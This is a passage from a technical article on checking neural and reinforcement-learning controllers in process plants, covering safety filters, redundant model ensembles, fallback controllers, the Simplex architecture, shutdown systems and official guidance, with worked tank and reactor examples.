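Wabersich and Zeilinger tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180° without passing 185°. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the margin grew from 2% one step ahead to 38% at the end of a 20-step plan. The filtered policy learned the task in eight attempts without breaking the limit, but the same policy broke it when run without the filter. The filter intervened less often as data from each attempt improved its model. They proved that for any margin there is some model error small enough to tolerate, but they chose the actual margin by running simulations.

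The filter in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) guarantees that a linear process stays within its limits under any series of disturbances below an assumed size. Engineers have to choose that size, and a disturbance from an unmodelled side reaction could exceed it.

Margins can also reduce production. In the earlier catalyst example, a filter still set for the old catalyst would allow the feed of 2 tonnes an hour that overheats the reactor. A filter with enough margin for fresh catalyst would always limit the feed to 1.5 tonnes an hour, half of what is safe with the old catalyst. A better solution is to update the catalyst activity in the model whenever the plant changes its catalyst.

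If the model error exceeds the margin, the filter may find no valid plan. In their 2021 paper, Wabersich and Zeilinger add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution, because it heavily penalises plans that exceed the limits instead of ruling them out. Its solution brings the process back to states where the ordinary filter works. In the tank that overfills by 5 cm, this method would keep the valve closing at full speed but could not prevent the spill.

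### Missing measurements and slow calculations

Every plan starts from the current state, so a filter also depends on accurate sensors and estimators. With the faulty feed meter described earlier, the filter would underestimate the unreacted feed in the batch reactor by 1.1 kmol and wrongly pass the 60 °C setpoint throughout.

Engineers can allow for this by planning from the worst state consistent with the measurements. If the true amount could be up to 1.1 kmol above the estimate, the filter has to keep the estimate below 2.9 kmol at 60 °C. It would then start to slow the feed after about 2.1 hours instead of 3.9, even in batches where the meter was accurate. A scale under the feed tank would make most of this margin unnecessary.

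Computing time matters less in process plants than in robots. Schoellig and colleagues explain that a predictive filter for a linear process with simple limits solves a quadratic program, for which fast methods exist. Nonlinear processes require solving harder problems. The optimiser that Hose and colleagues used took about 430 milliseconds for their small reactor, but the network in the batch example sends a new setpoint only every six minutes. The calculation would take longer for a plant with hundreds of states, and nonlinear problems generally have no guaranteed maximum solving time. If the calculation runs late, the filter can send the next command from its last valid plan.

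### Effects on the controller

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not make a controller less profitable, although many researchers assume it does. If a policy is trained to optimality with a perfect filter in place, the policy and filter together perform as well as the best safe policy. A perfect filter changes a command only when that command would take the process out of the largest control-invariant set. Real filters also change some safe commands because they use safety margins and approximate models, and the proof does not cover the resulting losses.

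The proof also requires the plant to use the same filter in operation as in training. A policy that trains without the filter may keep sending commands that the filter has to override, which Oh and colleagues note can make the process oscillate. A policy that trains with the filter has no incentive to learn to avoid unsafe commands, because the filter corrects every one before it takes effect. If engineers switch the filter off for maintenance, they should therefore switch off the neural controller too.

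## Comparing redundant networks and controllers

A cheaper check than a safety filter runs several networks or controllers side by side and treats disagreement between them as a warning.

### An alarm on the spread of five predictions

The idea goes back at least to a German patent application of 1995. The resulting European patent, EP 0762245, appears in the European Patent Office's *Method for detecting a faulty prediction in a neural process control* (2000). The procedure has five steps:

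1. Four sensors measure different process quantities, and each of five neural process models receives all four signals.
2. Each model, trained on data sets beforehand, makes a prediction.
3. A weighting stage combines the five predictions into one value for the regulator that acts on the process.
4. The same stage calculates the standard deviation of the predictions about their average.
5. If the standard deviation exceeds a set limit, an alarm sounds.

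Suppose the models predict a reactor's temperature, and the alarm sounds when the standard deviation of their predictions exceeds 1 °C. Predictions of 80.1, 79.8, 80.3, 80.0 and 79.8 °C have a standard deviation of about 0.2 °C, so they don't trigger the alarm. Predictions of 80, 84, 77, 81 and 73 °C would trigger it, because their standard deviation is about 4 °C.

Because the models share their sensors, one faulty sensor can shift every prediction by a similar amount. If all five predictions rise by 4 °C, the average is wrong by 4 °C but the spread is still 0.2 °C. The alarm checks only the predictions, so it also cannot detect a regulator that calculates a wrong command from good predictions.

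Giving the models different sensors would help with the first problem. Suppose each of four models omits a different sensor. A fault in sensor A then shifts three predictions by 4 °C and leaves the fourth unchanged, which gives a spread of about 2 °C and sets off the alarm. But the three models that agree are wrong, so a majority vote would pick their answer.

### Ensembles and other measures of uncertainty

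The present-day version is the deep ensemble, a group of networks with the same structure and training data but different random starting values. Like the networks in the learned safety filter described earlier, its members tend to disagree where the data are sparse. *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025) uses this disagreement to detect a model that does not fit the observations. However, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that measuring disagreement does not involve comparing a new input with the training inputs. If the networks all reach nearly the same solution, they disagree little even when that solution is wrong.

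Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, measured this effect. Chavare trained ten networks on 85 crash simulations to predict how far a car's bumper beam moves, then tested them on five more simulations. Nine networks had almost identical average errors, between 2.45 and 2.50%. A band of two standard deviations on each side of the ten networks' average prediction should contain the true value about 95% of the time, but it contained it only 42% of the time. In the worst test, the band was 2.4 mm wide and contained the true value 5% of the time. The band did better in three tests, mainly because the tenth network had trained badly and disagreed with the rest, which widened the band.

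Chavare also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with one network while randomly switching off some of its units. The resulting band contained the true value throughout all five tests, although the predictions were less accurate. But its average width varied only from 12.6 to 15.3 mm between tests, and it was narrowest in a test with an above-average error. Such a band gives a reasonable safety margin but does little to identify which predictions are bad. *Position* (2025) adds that dropout and ensembles both involve techniques that can bias a network, and shows ensembles underestimating the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge when such a bias is present.

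Another approach compares the input directly with the training data. The patent *Method for operating a neural network with missing and/or incomplete data* rates the reliability of an output by the number of training points near the input. The European Patent Office's *Method of Determining the Validity Range for an Artificial Neural Network* (1998) addresses the same problem. For the chlorine pump described earlier, such a count would flag the rarely recorded high flow at which the network underdosed. It would not help after the catalyst change, because the readings still resembled the training data.

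### What independence would be worth

Suppose two models each examine every command, either one can raise an alarm, and each misses 5% of wrong commands. If their misses are independent, both miss the same wrong command with probability

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

Now suppose that 30% of each model's misses have a shared cause, such as a gap in the records, that always makes both models miss. The joint probability is then at least 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, six times the independent figure. If the remaining misses are independent, the total is about 0.016. The second model therefore cuts misses by a factor of about three, rather than the factor of 20 expected under independence.

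Adding a third model with the same shared cause lowers the figure only from 0.016 to 0.015, and adding more models cannot lower it further. Halving the shared portion to 15% would lower it to about 0.009 with only two models.

Even models with no shared flaw can miss the same commands if some commands are harder to judge than others. Suppose each model misses 1% of the easy cases, which make up nine-tenths of all wrong commands, and 41% of the hard ones. Each still misses 5% overall. If the misses are independent within each group, the joint probability is

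0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 0.017

A second model also adds false alarms. With a command every six minutes and a false-alarm rate of 1% per model, one model raises 2.4 false alarms a day and two independent models raise 4.8.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers have tested the independence assumption. Duplicate hardware works well because parts wear out at different times, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that duplication does not automatically protect against design faults in software. In the extreme case, two computers running copies of the same program make exactly the same design errors.

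In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared 241 output values per test with those of a trusted program.

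The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, only about 126 such tests would be expected if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities sometimes failed together. Some students, for example, checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also counts.

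Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations assuming independent failures overstate the benefit of redundancy, not that redundancy is useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages, and their results support both points. Two or more programs failed together in 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent, and programs in different languages and from different agents shared faults. Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131.

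The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three, which used majority voting, failed 419 times. Voting removes mistakes made by only one program, but if two of the three make the same mistake, the group gives the wrong answer. The main shared mistake was to draw a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Engineers cannot easily prove that two checks are independent enough. To show with 95% confidence that two models jointly miss fewer than 0.25% of wrong commands, they would need to test about 1,200 independent examples of wrong commands without a joint miss. A simulator could supply these examples, but only for errors that somebody thought to simulate. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence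 when the failure rates are much smaller.

### Shared errors among networks

Networks trained on the same data have even more in common than students who read the same specification. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI weather models with very different designs but largely the same training data. The correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.51 for one-day forecasts and 0.60 for seven-day forecasts.

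If M models have errors of equal size and a correlation of r between each pair, their average is as accurate as that of

M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

independent models. Ten models with r = 0.51 are therefore worth about 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth fewer than two. Part of the correlation comes from the weather's own unpredictability, which affects any model. A process plant has a counterpart in disturbances that no sensor measures.

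Studies of other kinds of network have found similar patterns. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, so improving both networks in a pair could make their disagreement less informative. These correlations may not carry over to process control, so engineers would have to measure them for the networks in their own plant.

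Disagreement can still help identify wrong answers. *Wrong Together* (2026) tested this on language models that simulate users. When the models estimated differences between cases, disagreement was higher for an invalid estimate than for a valid one about 87% of the time. Referring the most disputed estimates to people reduced the share of wrong answers among the rest. But about half of the remaining estimates stayed unresolved at every threshold the researchers set, so low disagreement did not guarantee that an answer was right.

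### Which differences help

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) measured how often exactly one of two classifiers was right. This happened least often when the two differed only in their random starting values, and more often as their training methods diverged, with different training data having the largest effect. One reason shared data matter, according to *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), is that noise in the data affects every network, so averaging the networks does not reduce it.

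In a plant, the choice depends on which error the engineers want to find.

| Difference between the models | Errors the comparison can reveal | Errors the models may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Chance results of training | Gaps and biases in the records, sensor faults |
| Training data | Gaps in one set of records; a gain reversed by feedback, if the other set contains test moves | Sensor faults, unmeasured states |
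| Sensors | A fault in an instrument that only one model uses | Biases in records from the same period of operation |
| A physical model instead of a second network | Wrong slopes and gaps in the records | Sensor faults, effects missing from both models |

A physical model can be a better check on a network than a second network is, even if the physical model is less accurate. Suppose both networks' errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The physical model's errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 °C and a correlation of 0.3 with the first network's. When the first network is wrong by 3 °C, the second is on average wrong by 2.7 °C in the same direction, so their outputs differ by an average of only 0.3 °C. The physical model is on average wrong by 1.1 °C in that direction, so its output differs from the first network's by an average of 1.9 °C.

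The physical model also differs more from the network in normal operation, so its alarm needs a wider threshold, but its gap is still about 1.5 times the usual size, compared with 0.7 times for the second network. Weather forecasts support the same choice. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) found that AI and physics-based models gave better combined forecasts when their errors were more complementary.

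### A conventional controller running alongside

Most plants that install a neural controller already have a conventional one. The conventional controller can keep calculating commands without sending them, while a program compares each command with the network's. Aircraft have used this kind of comparison for decades. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's slat and flap control, in which two different programs ran on separate processors. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a set delay, and the crew had backup procedures for landing safely.

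In the batch reactor described earlier, the conventional recipe keeps the setpoint at 80 °C while the network lowers it to 60 °C in steps of 1 K every six minutes. A comparator with a threshold of 5 K would raise an alarm at the sixth step, more than an hour before the feed begins. The comparator does not need to measure unreacted feed, because the recipe reflects what the engineers know about the reaction.

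But the same comparator would also reject 70 °C, which would be an improvement. At that setpoint the batch makes about half as much by-product as at 80 °C, and a cooling failure would heat it to only 103 °C, which is safe. A threshold of 15 K would allow 70 °C and still stop 60 °C. But to choose that threshold, engineers would have to calculate how much feed accumulates at each temperature, and they could then build that calculation into the check.

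A PID controller is awkward to use as the comparator because of its integral term. Suppose the network safely holds a tank at 205 cm while the idle PID controller's setpoint is 200 cm. If the integral term changes the PID command by 0.2 points a minute for each centimetre of error, the two commands drift apart by 1 point a minute, and a threshold of 10 points produces a false alarm within about ten minutes. Engineers can prevent this by resetting the idle controller to the network's last command at every step. But the comparison then covers only one step at a time, so a slow drift in the network's command can go undetected, just as it can with a rate limit.

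Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Synergistic Integration of Reinforcement Learning with Conventional Process Control*, combines the two controllers' commands instead of checking one against the other:

u = w·u_RL + (1 − w)·u_PID

The weight w depends on how well each controller has performed, with recent results counting most. On a simulated fuel-cell plant, the learned policy eventually outperformed the PID controllers, and control reverted to them when unfamiliar conditions made the policy perform badly.

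This arrangement limits damage while a policy is learning, but a policy with a long good record will have a weight near 1 when a rare hazard arrives. In the tank example, the highest safe opening was 58.2%. If the network outputs 60% and the PID controller outputs 50%, the blended opening is safe only while the network's weight, w, is at most 0.82. The weight falls after performance deteriorates, which may be too late to prevent the overflow.

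### Disagreement with the operator

Operators also compare the network's commands with what they would do themselves, and the two can conflict. Wen (2023), in *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, studied such conflicts by simulating an oil and gas separator and a stirred-tank reactor. Wen traces them to contradictory observations, states, goals or actions, and lists sensor faults, cyberattacks, human errors and sabotage among the triggers. The simulations show how a conflict can develop, but not how often one occurs in real plants.

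These distinctions matter because the same disagreement over a valve can have different causes. Suppose an operator wants to close a tank's inlet and the network wants to open it. If the operator sees 3.5 m in the sight glass while the network receives a reading of 2 m, somebody should check the sensor. If both have the same reading but the network has learned to favour throughput, the question is how much margin the plant needs. An operator can't distinguish these cases from the two valve positions alone, so the display should also show the measurements and the predicted result behind each command.

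The operator's disagreement also doesn't prove that the network is wrong, as with the unfamiliar valve movements at Yokkaichi. A plant installs a neural controller partly to find settings that its staff and older controllers have missed, so successful commands will sometimes set off a disagreement alarm.

This can make the alarm hard to take seriously. Suppose one command in 1,000 is wrong, and a comparator flags 95% of the wrong commands and 5% of the right ones. Only about one alarm in 50 would be for a wrong command. After dozens of alarms for commands that turned out to be improvements, an operator could easily dismiss the one that mattered. Testing both commands on a process model before alerting the operator would prevent some of the false alarms, if the model includes the hazard.

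## What the plant should do when a check fails

After a check rejects a command, the valve still has to be in some position, and the process keeps changing. The plant can hold the last command, switch to a simpler, trusted fallback controller, hand over to the operator or shut down, but each of these can be unsafe.

### Four possible responses

In the example of the tank that overflows at 4 m, the level is 3.5 m, the inlet valve is 55% open, and a check has just rejected a command to open the valve to 60%.

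| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Hold the valve at 55% | The level rises by 15 cm a minute, and the tank overflows after 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| A fallback controller closes the valve to 40% at 5 points a minute | The level peaks at 3.73 m |
| An operator closes the valve after 10 minutes | The tank overflows before the operator acts |
| A separate shut-off valve closes at once | The level falls by 40 cm a minute, and in less than nine minutes the tank is empty and the outlet pump runs dry |

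Holding the last command works when the process is steady and the fault is short, such as a command that arrives a few seconds late. In the tank, the fallback controller can prevent an overflow if the hold lasts less than 1 minute 50 seconds, so a hold needs a timer. In the batch reactor described earlier, unreacted feed would keep building up if the setpoint were held at 60 °C while the feed runs.

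The fallback controller works in the tank but could make the batch worse. Suppose a check on the reactor's safety condition, T + 15n ≤ 120, fails at 60 °C with 4 kmol of unreacted B. The conventional recipe would raise the setpoint back to 80 °C at 15 K an hour. If the feed keeps running, T + 15n starts rising from its limit at about 22 an hour. If the feed stops first, it falls at about 8 an hour. The fallback therefore has to specify the order of the steps as well as the final setpoint. It also needs sound measurements, because if a faulty sensor caused the network's error, a PID controller using the same sensor will make a similar one.

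Operators can notice things that no program has modelled, but they need time and often make mistakes. Britain's HSE, in undated guidance on control systems, assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about once in 10 demands, or once in 100 at best. If a check handed over the process ten times a year, the operator would typically mishandle one handover. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with international partners, also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

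A shutdown is safe only if the plant has a safe state to go to. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as isolating equipment or cutting its power, from protection that needs continued action, such as emergency cooling. The batch reactor needs the second kind. Stopping the feed helps, but the cooling pump has to keep running because unreacted feed is dangerous without cooling. HSE also notes that losing the stirrer can start a runaway reaction, because it reduces heat transfer. At a waterworks, stopping only the chlorine pump would send untreated water to customers, so the flow has to stop too.

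Shutdowns also have drawbacks that limit how often a plant can use them. If a check examines a command every six minutes and wrongly rejects one in 1,000, a plant that shut down after each rejection would have about 88 needless shutdowns a year. After each one, the plant has to start up again, under unusual conditions for which the network often has little training data. Switching to a fallback controller is therefore a better response to a rejected command than shutting down, provided the fallback can still recover the process. If it can't, or if nobody knows which measurements to trust, the plant has to move to its safe state.

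### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, builds a fallback into the control system. It has an untrusted controller that performs well, a trusted controller that engineers can analyse fully, and a switch between them. In a process plant, the untrusted controller could be a neural controller, the trusted one a simple controller that returns the process to a safe region, and the switch a small program that monitors the state of the process.

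The switch has to act while the trusted controller can still recover the process, allowing for the switch's own delay. The states from which the trusted controller can recover are often only some of the recoverable states, because it may not use the best possible series of commands.

In the tank, let h be the level in cm, e the number of points by which the valve opening exceeds 40%, and Δ the time in minutes before the trusted controller takes over. In the worst case, the network spends that time opening the valve at 5 points a minute. The level then rises by eΔ + 2.5Δ², and the valve ends at e + 5Δ. Closing it from there adds another (e + 5Δ)²/10 cm. The switch must therefore act before

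h + e²/10 + 2eΔ + 5Δ² = 400

With the valve 55% open, the highest level at which it can safely wait depends strongly on the delay.

| Delay before the trusted controller takes over | Highest safe level (cm) |
|---|---|
| None | 377 |
| 10 seconds | 372 |
| 1 minute | 342 |
| 2 minutes | 297 |

A switch with a one-minute delay would have taken over before the level reached 350 cm. A safety filter can intervene later because it checks each proposed command, whereas this switch checks only the state and must be set to allow for the worst possible command.

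The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it did so as soon as the level fell below the threshold, the network could push the level up again, and the two controllers would keep alternating. Engineers can require a wider margin before the return, such as a level below 250 cm with the valve at 40%, and keep the network off after repeated takeovers until someone finds the cause.

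Even the trusted controller cannot prevent every overflow. If the tank's outlet pump stops, the valve must close completely. Closing it from 55% open at 5 percentage points a minute takes 11 minutes, during which the level rises by about 3 m. From a level of 3.5 m, the tank would overflow in less than a minute, and only a faster, separate shut-off valve could prevent it.

### Deciding whether to use a policy at all

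The method in *DEPLOY-RL* also uses a fallback controller, but it decides before the network takes control. It tests a finished policy in simulation, then approves it, rejects it or abstains. When it abstains, the plant uses PID or MPC instead. The method does not check the individual commands that an approved policy later sends.

The method first looks for the conditions under which the policy fails. Engineers describe the stresses the plant may face, such as sensor noise, delays and drift, and how likely each is. The paper calls this description a contract. In the experiments, it consisted of 70% normal conditions and 30% stressed ones. Each simulated run receives a score

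f = 1 − (0.5v + 0.3c + 0.2t/H)

where v is the rate at which the policy breaks limits, c measures the worst 5% of outcomes, t is the recovery time and H is the length of the run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. This is not a strict safety test. A run with v = 0.2, c = 0.2 and t/H = 0.1 scores 0.82 and passes, although the policy broke limits a fifth of the time.

Testing every combination of stresses would take too many simulations, so a statistical model predicts the score for untested conditions. The program chooses the next condition x to simulate by maximising

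−|μ(x) − 0.8| + βσ(x) + γw(x)

Here μ is the predicted score, σ is its uncertainty, and w is larger for conditions that are more likely under the contract. The constants β and γ set the balance. The search therefore favours conditions that are close to the boundary between passing and failing, poorly understood and likely to occur. It needed 152 simulations on average.

A neural network then uses the search results to predict the policy's risk, p. To find out how far to trust such predictions, the researchers used about 500 other policies. They labelled each one unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of fresh scenarios drawn from the contract. An unsafe policy received an error score of 1 − p, and a safe one received zero. The method sorts these scores and takes a value q near the 90th percentile as its safety margin. It then applies three rules:

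- If p + q is at most 0.05, it approves the policy.
- If p is above 0.05, it rejects the policy.
- Otherwise, it abstains.

With q = 0.03, for example, a predicted risk of 0.01 leads to approval, 0.03 to abstention and 0.08 to rejection.

The guarantee follows from the error scores. If the method approves an unsafe policy, p is at most 0.05, so the policy's error score is at least 0.95, far above q. A new policy drawn in the same way as the 500 has at most a 10% chance of an error score above q, so the chance that it is both unsafe and approved is also at most 10%. The share of approved policies that are unsafe can be higher. If the method approved only half of all policies, up to a fifth of the approved ones could be unsafe.

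The proof needs four assumptions:

- The new policy and the calibration policies are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source and their order carries no information.
- The scenarios used for the safety labels are separate from those used in the search and in training the risk predictor.
- The risk predictor does not change after training and has not learned from any of the policies involved.
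- The maximum acceptable failure rate, here 5%, is below 50%.

The first is the hardest to meet in practice. A plant would normally train many policies and submit the best one, and the paper lists such selection among the things that break the assumption. The paper's calibration policies came from 18 combinations of training settings and 28 random seeds, which it calls a practical approximation.

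The researchers tested the method on two simulated processes. The first was a proprietary model of a paper machine with 18 sensors and three actuators. Each run lasted 480 one-minute steps, and the policy had to keep the paper's weight per unit area within 2% of its target and the moisture within 1.5%. The second was the Tennessee Eastman benchmark described earlier, with runs of 960 three-minute steps (48 hours).

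The table gives averages over both processes. The false-go rate is the percentage of deployed policies that fail, and coverage is the percentage of policies that receive a definite decision.

| Method | False-go rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *DEPLOY-RL* | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Approval based on an ensemble of networks | 8.6% | 79.8% |
| Robust MPC | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| MPC | 18.7% | 93.2% |
| PID | 22.3% | 94.1% |

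The false-go rate was 3.7% for papermaking and 5.1% for Tennessee Eastman. The comparison with the ensemble, which the paper treats as the best baseline, somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. In a separate comparison at 85% coverage, *DEPLOY-RL* had a false-go rate of 4.8% and needed 152 simulations, while an older boundary-search method had a rate of 7.2% and needed 185. Abstention contributed most to the result, and without it the false-go rate rose to 16.4%.

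The guarantee holds only under the conditions in the contract. When the actual conditions differed from these by 30%, the false-go rate reached 19.4%, almost twice the guaranteed limit. Regular recalibration reduced the rate to 9.2%. Abstaining does not make the plant safe by itself, because the conventional controllers, PID and MPC, failed more often than the approved policies. Engineers therefore have to test the fallback under the same stresses.

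Even a correctly approved policy may fail in up to 5% of scenarios. If actual operation matched the Tennessee Eastman contract, a policy at that limit would fail in one 48-hour run in 20, or about nine times a year. A failure here means a low score, not necessarily an accident, but the plant still needs checks on individual commands and a separate shutdown system. The simulator must also include the hazard. If the batch reactor model left out cooling failures, the method could approve the policy that chooses 60 °C.

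### How often the shutdown system has to act

Every time a controller drives the process to a trip limit, it places a demand on the safety instrumented system. The expected number of hazardous events is

events per year = demands per year × probability that the trip fails

If there is one demand on the trip every ten years and its probability of failure on demand is 0.01, the expected rate of hazardous events is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years. If a new controller causes one demand a year, the rate rises tenfold to 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one in 100 years, even though the trip is as reliable as before.

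To return to 0.001 events a year, engineers would need to reduce the trip's failure probability to 0.001 or prevent 90% of the demands. Testing the trip more often can help reduce its failure probability. HSE's rule of thumb is to test a rarely used trip about ten times as often as it has to act. A trip with one demand in ten years would need a test every year, and one with a demand every year would need a test about every five weeks.

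IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, limits how reliable engineers may assume an ordinary control system to be. Under the first edition (IEC, 2003), they could not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years, unless the control system itself met the standard. IEC replaced that edition in 2016, but the safety consultancy Kenexis still discusses the limit as a current rule in its podcast. The example of one demand in ten years is therefore close to the best that engineers may claim for an ordinary controller.

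The limit does not show that a neural controller is this reliable, and HSE expects evidence from similar applications, reliability analysis or industry data. To show a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour with 95% confidence, a plant would need about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. The four years of service reported at Yokkaichi, if continuous and free of such failures, would show only that the rate is below about 0.75 failures a year. With a trip that fails once in 100 demands, that rate gives 0.0075 events a year instead of 0.001.

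A safety filter can reduce the number of demands, but IEC 61511 limits the credit for checks inside the ordinary control system. According to O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511*, engineers may count one protective layer there if the control system is also the cause of the hazard, and two if it is not. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* puts the maximum total risk reduction for two layers at 100, which implies a factor of 10 for each. If a neural controller, a filter and an ensemble alarm all run in that control system, the plant may count only a factor of 10 for the filter and alarm together, however well they perform in simulation.

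### Why the shutdown system must be independent

The formula for hazardous events applies only if the trip does not fail for the same reason as the controller. Suppose a tank's level sensor sticks once in 20 years and the controller then keeps filling the tank. If the trip has its own sensor and fails once in 100 demands, the tank overflows 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 times a year. If the trip uses the same sensor as the controller, every such fault causes an overflow, so the rate is 0.05 a year, a hundred times higher.

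IEC requires the safety instrumented system to be separate enough from an ordinary control system that the safety system's function is not compromised. Engineers may share a device between the two only if analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The systems may exchange information, so a neural controller could read the safety trip's sensors, but it should not be able to change a trip limit, bypass the trip or hold open the valve that the trip has to close.

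A trip that relied on a neural estimate of unreacted feed could also fail together with the controller if both networks learned from the same records. Chambers (2025), an HSE scientist, warns in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* that engineers cannot assume protective layers are independent when those layers use AI. The presentation does not represent the regulator's policy.

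Chambers gives a worked example for a self-driving factory vehicle. A navigation error occurs 0.1 times a year, and four protective layers have failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1. Multiplying the error rate by these probabilities gives 10⁻⁶ collisions a year, a tenth of the target of 10⁻⁵. But Chambers notes that one layer, an AI anomaly detector, might fail with the main AI if both were trained on similar data. If it always did, the rate would rise to 10⁻⁵, leaving no margin. Two other layers, a remote override and an emergency stop button, both need an operator to act. If one inattentive operator failed to use either, the rate would rise by another factor of 10.

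### When the trip measures the wrong thing

Even an independent, reliable trip gives no protection against a hazard it does not measure. In the cold batch, for example, a high-temperature trip on the feed acts too late to help, so its failure probability for this hazard is 1.

With that trip alone, a hazardous event would occur once every 17 or 18 years, as estimated earlier, or about 0.057 times a year. Adding a separate interlock that stopped the feed whenever the reactor was too cold, and failed once in 100 demands, would reduce the rate to about 0.0006 a year.

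A trip can also measure the right variable but act too late. Suppose a trip on the tank is set at 3.8 m and takes 30 seconds to stop the inflow. It can handle a level that rises by up to 40 cm a minute, the rate at a valve opening of 80%. This may have been enough when operators never opened the valve past 60%. If a neural controller opens it fully, the level rises at 60 cm a minute, or 30 cm before the inflow stops, and the tank overflows.

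When engineers specify a safety instrumented system, IEC requires them to record the assumed sources and rates of demand, the trip points, the response times and the plant's operating modes. A new neural controller can change several of these assumptions, so engineers should review the specification before installing the controller. HSE says that if wrong quantities in a batch process could cause an unintended reaction, something other than the control system has to protect against it.

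### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance strongly supports fallbacks and independent protection but gives much less advice on plausible but wrong commands. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person involved, and to ensure every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend setting "thresholds for defaulting back to non-AI systems". They urge caution when AI controls equipment directly, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

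The CISA guidance does not mention wrong commands that stay within their permitted range. It warns that AI can produce plausible but false information, but the concern is that this will mislead people. For AI agents, it suggests error-checking to keep outputs "within the expected bounds", but a plausible but wrong command would pass that test. The closest it comes to a cross-check is advising that staff be trained to compare AI outputs with alternative sensors. It does not require checking each command against a process model, and all its recommendations are voluntary.

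*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers using conventional safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment, using AI inside safety functions, and using AI to design them. Technical reports inform engineers but set no requirements, so this one cannot oblige a plant to add a cross-check. The British guide *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024) says that a successor, TS 22440, will turn the report into preliminary requirements, with publication planned for 2026. The comment period for a draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains application examples, closed in April 2026.

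The IET guide warns that AI can increase the demands on a safety system. It says many applications will probably need a rule-based layer to keep the AI within safe limits. This layer's ability to stop a plausible but wrong command depends on whether engineers apply the limits to the valve alone or to the predicted state of the process.

Japan's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, cover five uses of machine learning, including the optimisation of plant operation. Engineers first define what the whole system must achieve, then how well the machine-learning component must avoid risk and perform, and finally the quality of its data, model and operation. Assessing a component over its life in this way is a different task from testing each command.

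The required quality depends on the risk level that engineers assign. In the guidelines' example of a system that detects early signs of abnormality, a low risk level leads to the lowest level of data requirements, under which developers must cover normal operation thoroughly but need not cover abnormal conditions. If engineers gave a neural controller the same rating, its training data could omit the states in which an ordinary command becomes dangerous.

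HSE's older guidance comes closest to asking for a check on commands. It calls for control systems that "prevent or verify operator commands which might place a demand upon the protective system". This applies to commands from people. The guidance separately describes learning systems in direct control of a process as novel and in need of their own risk assessment. If the same rule applied to a neural controller, any command that could drive the process to a trip would need a cross-check.
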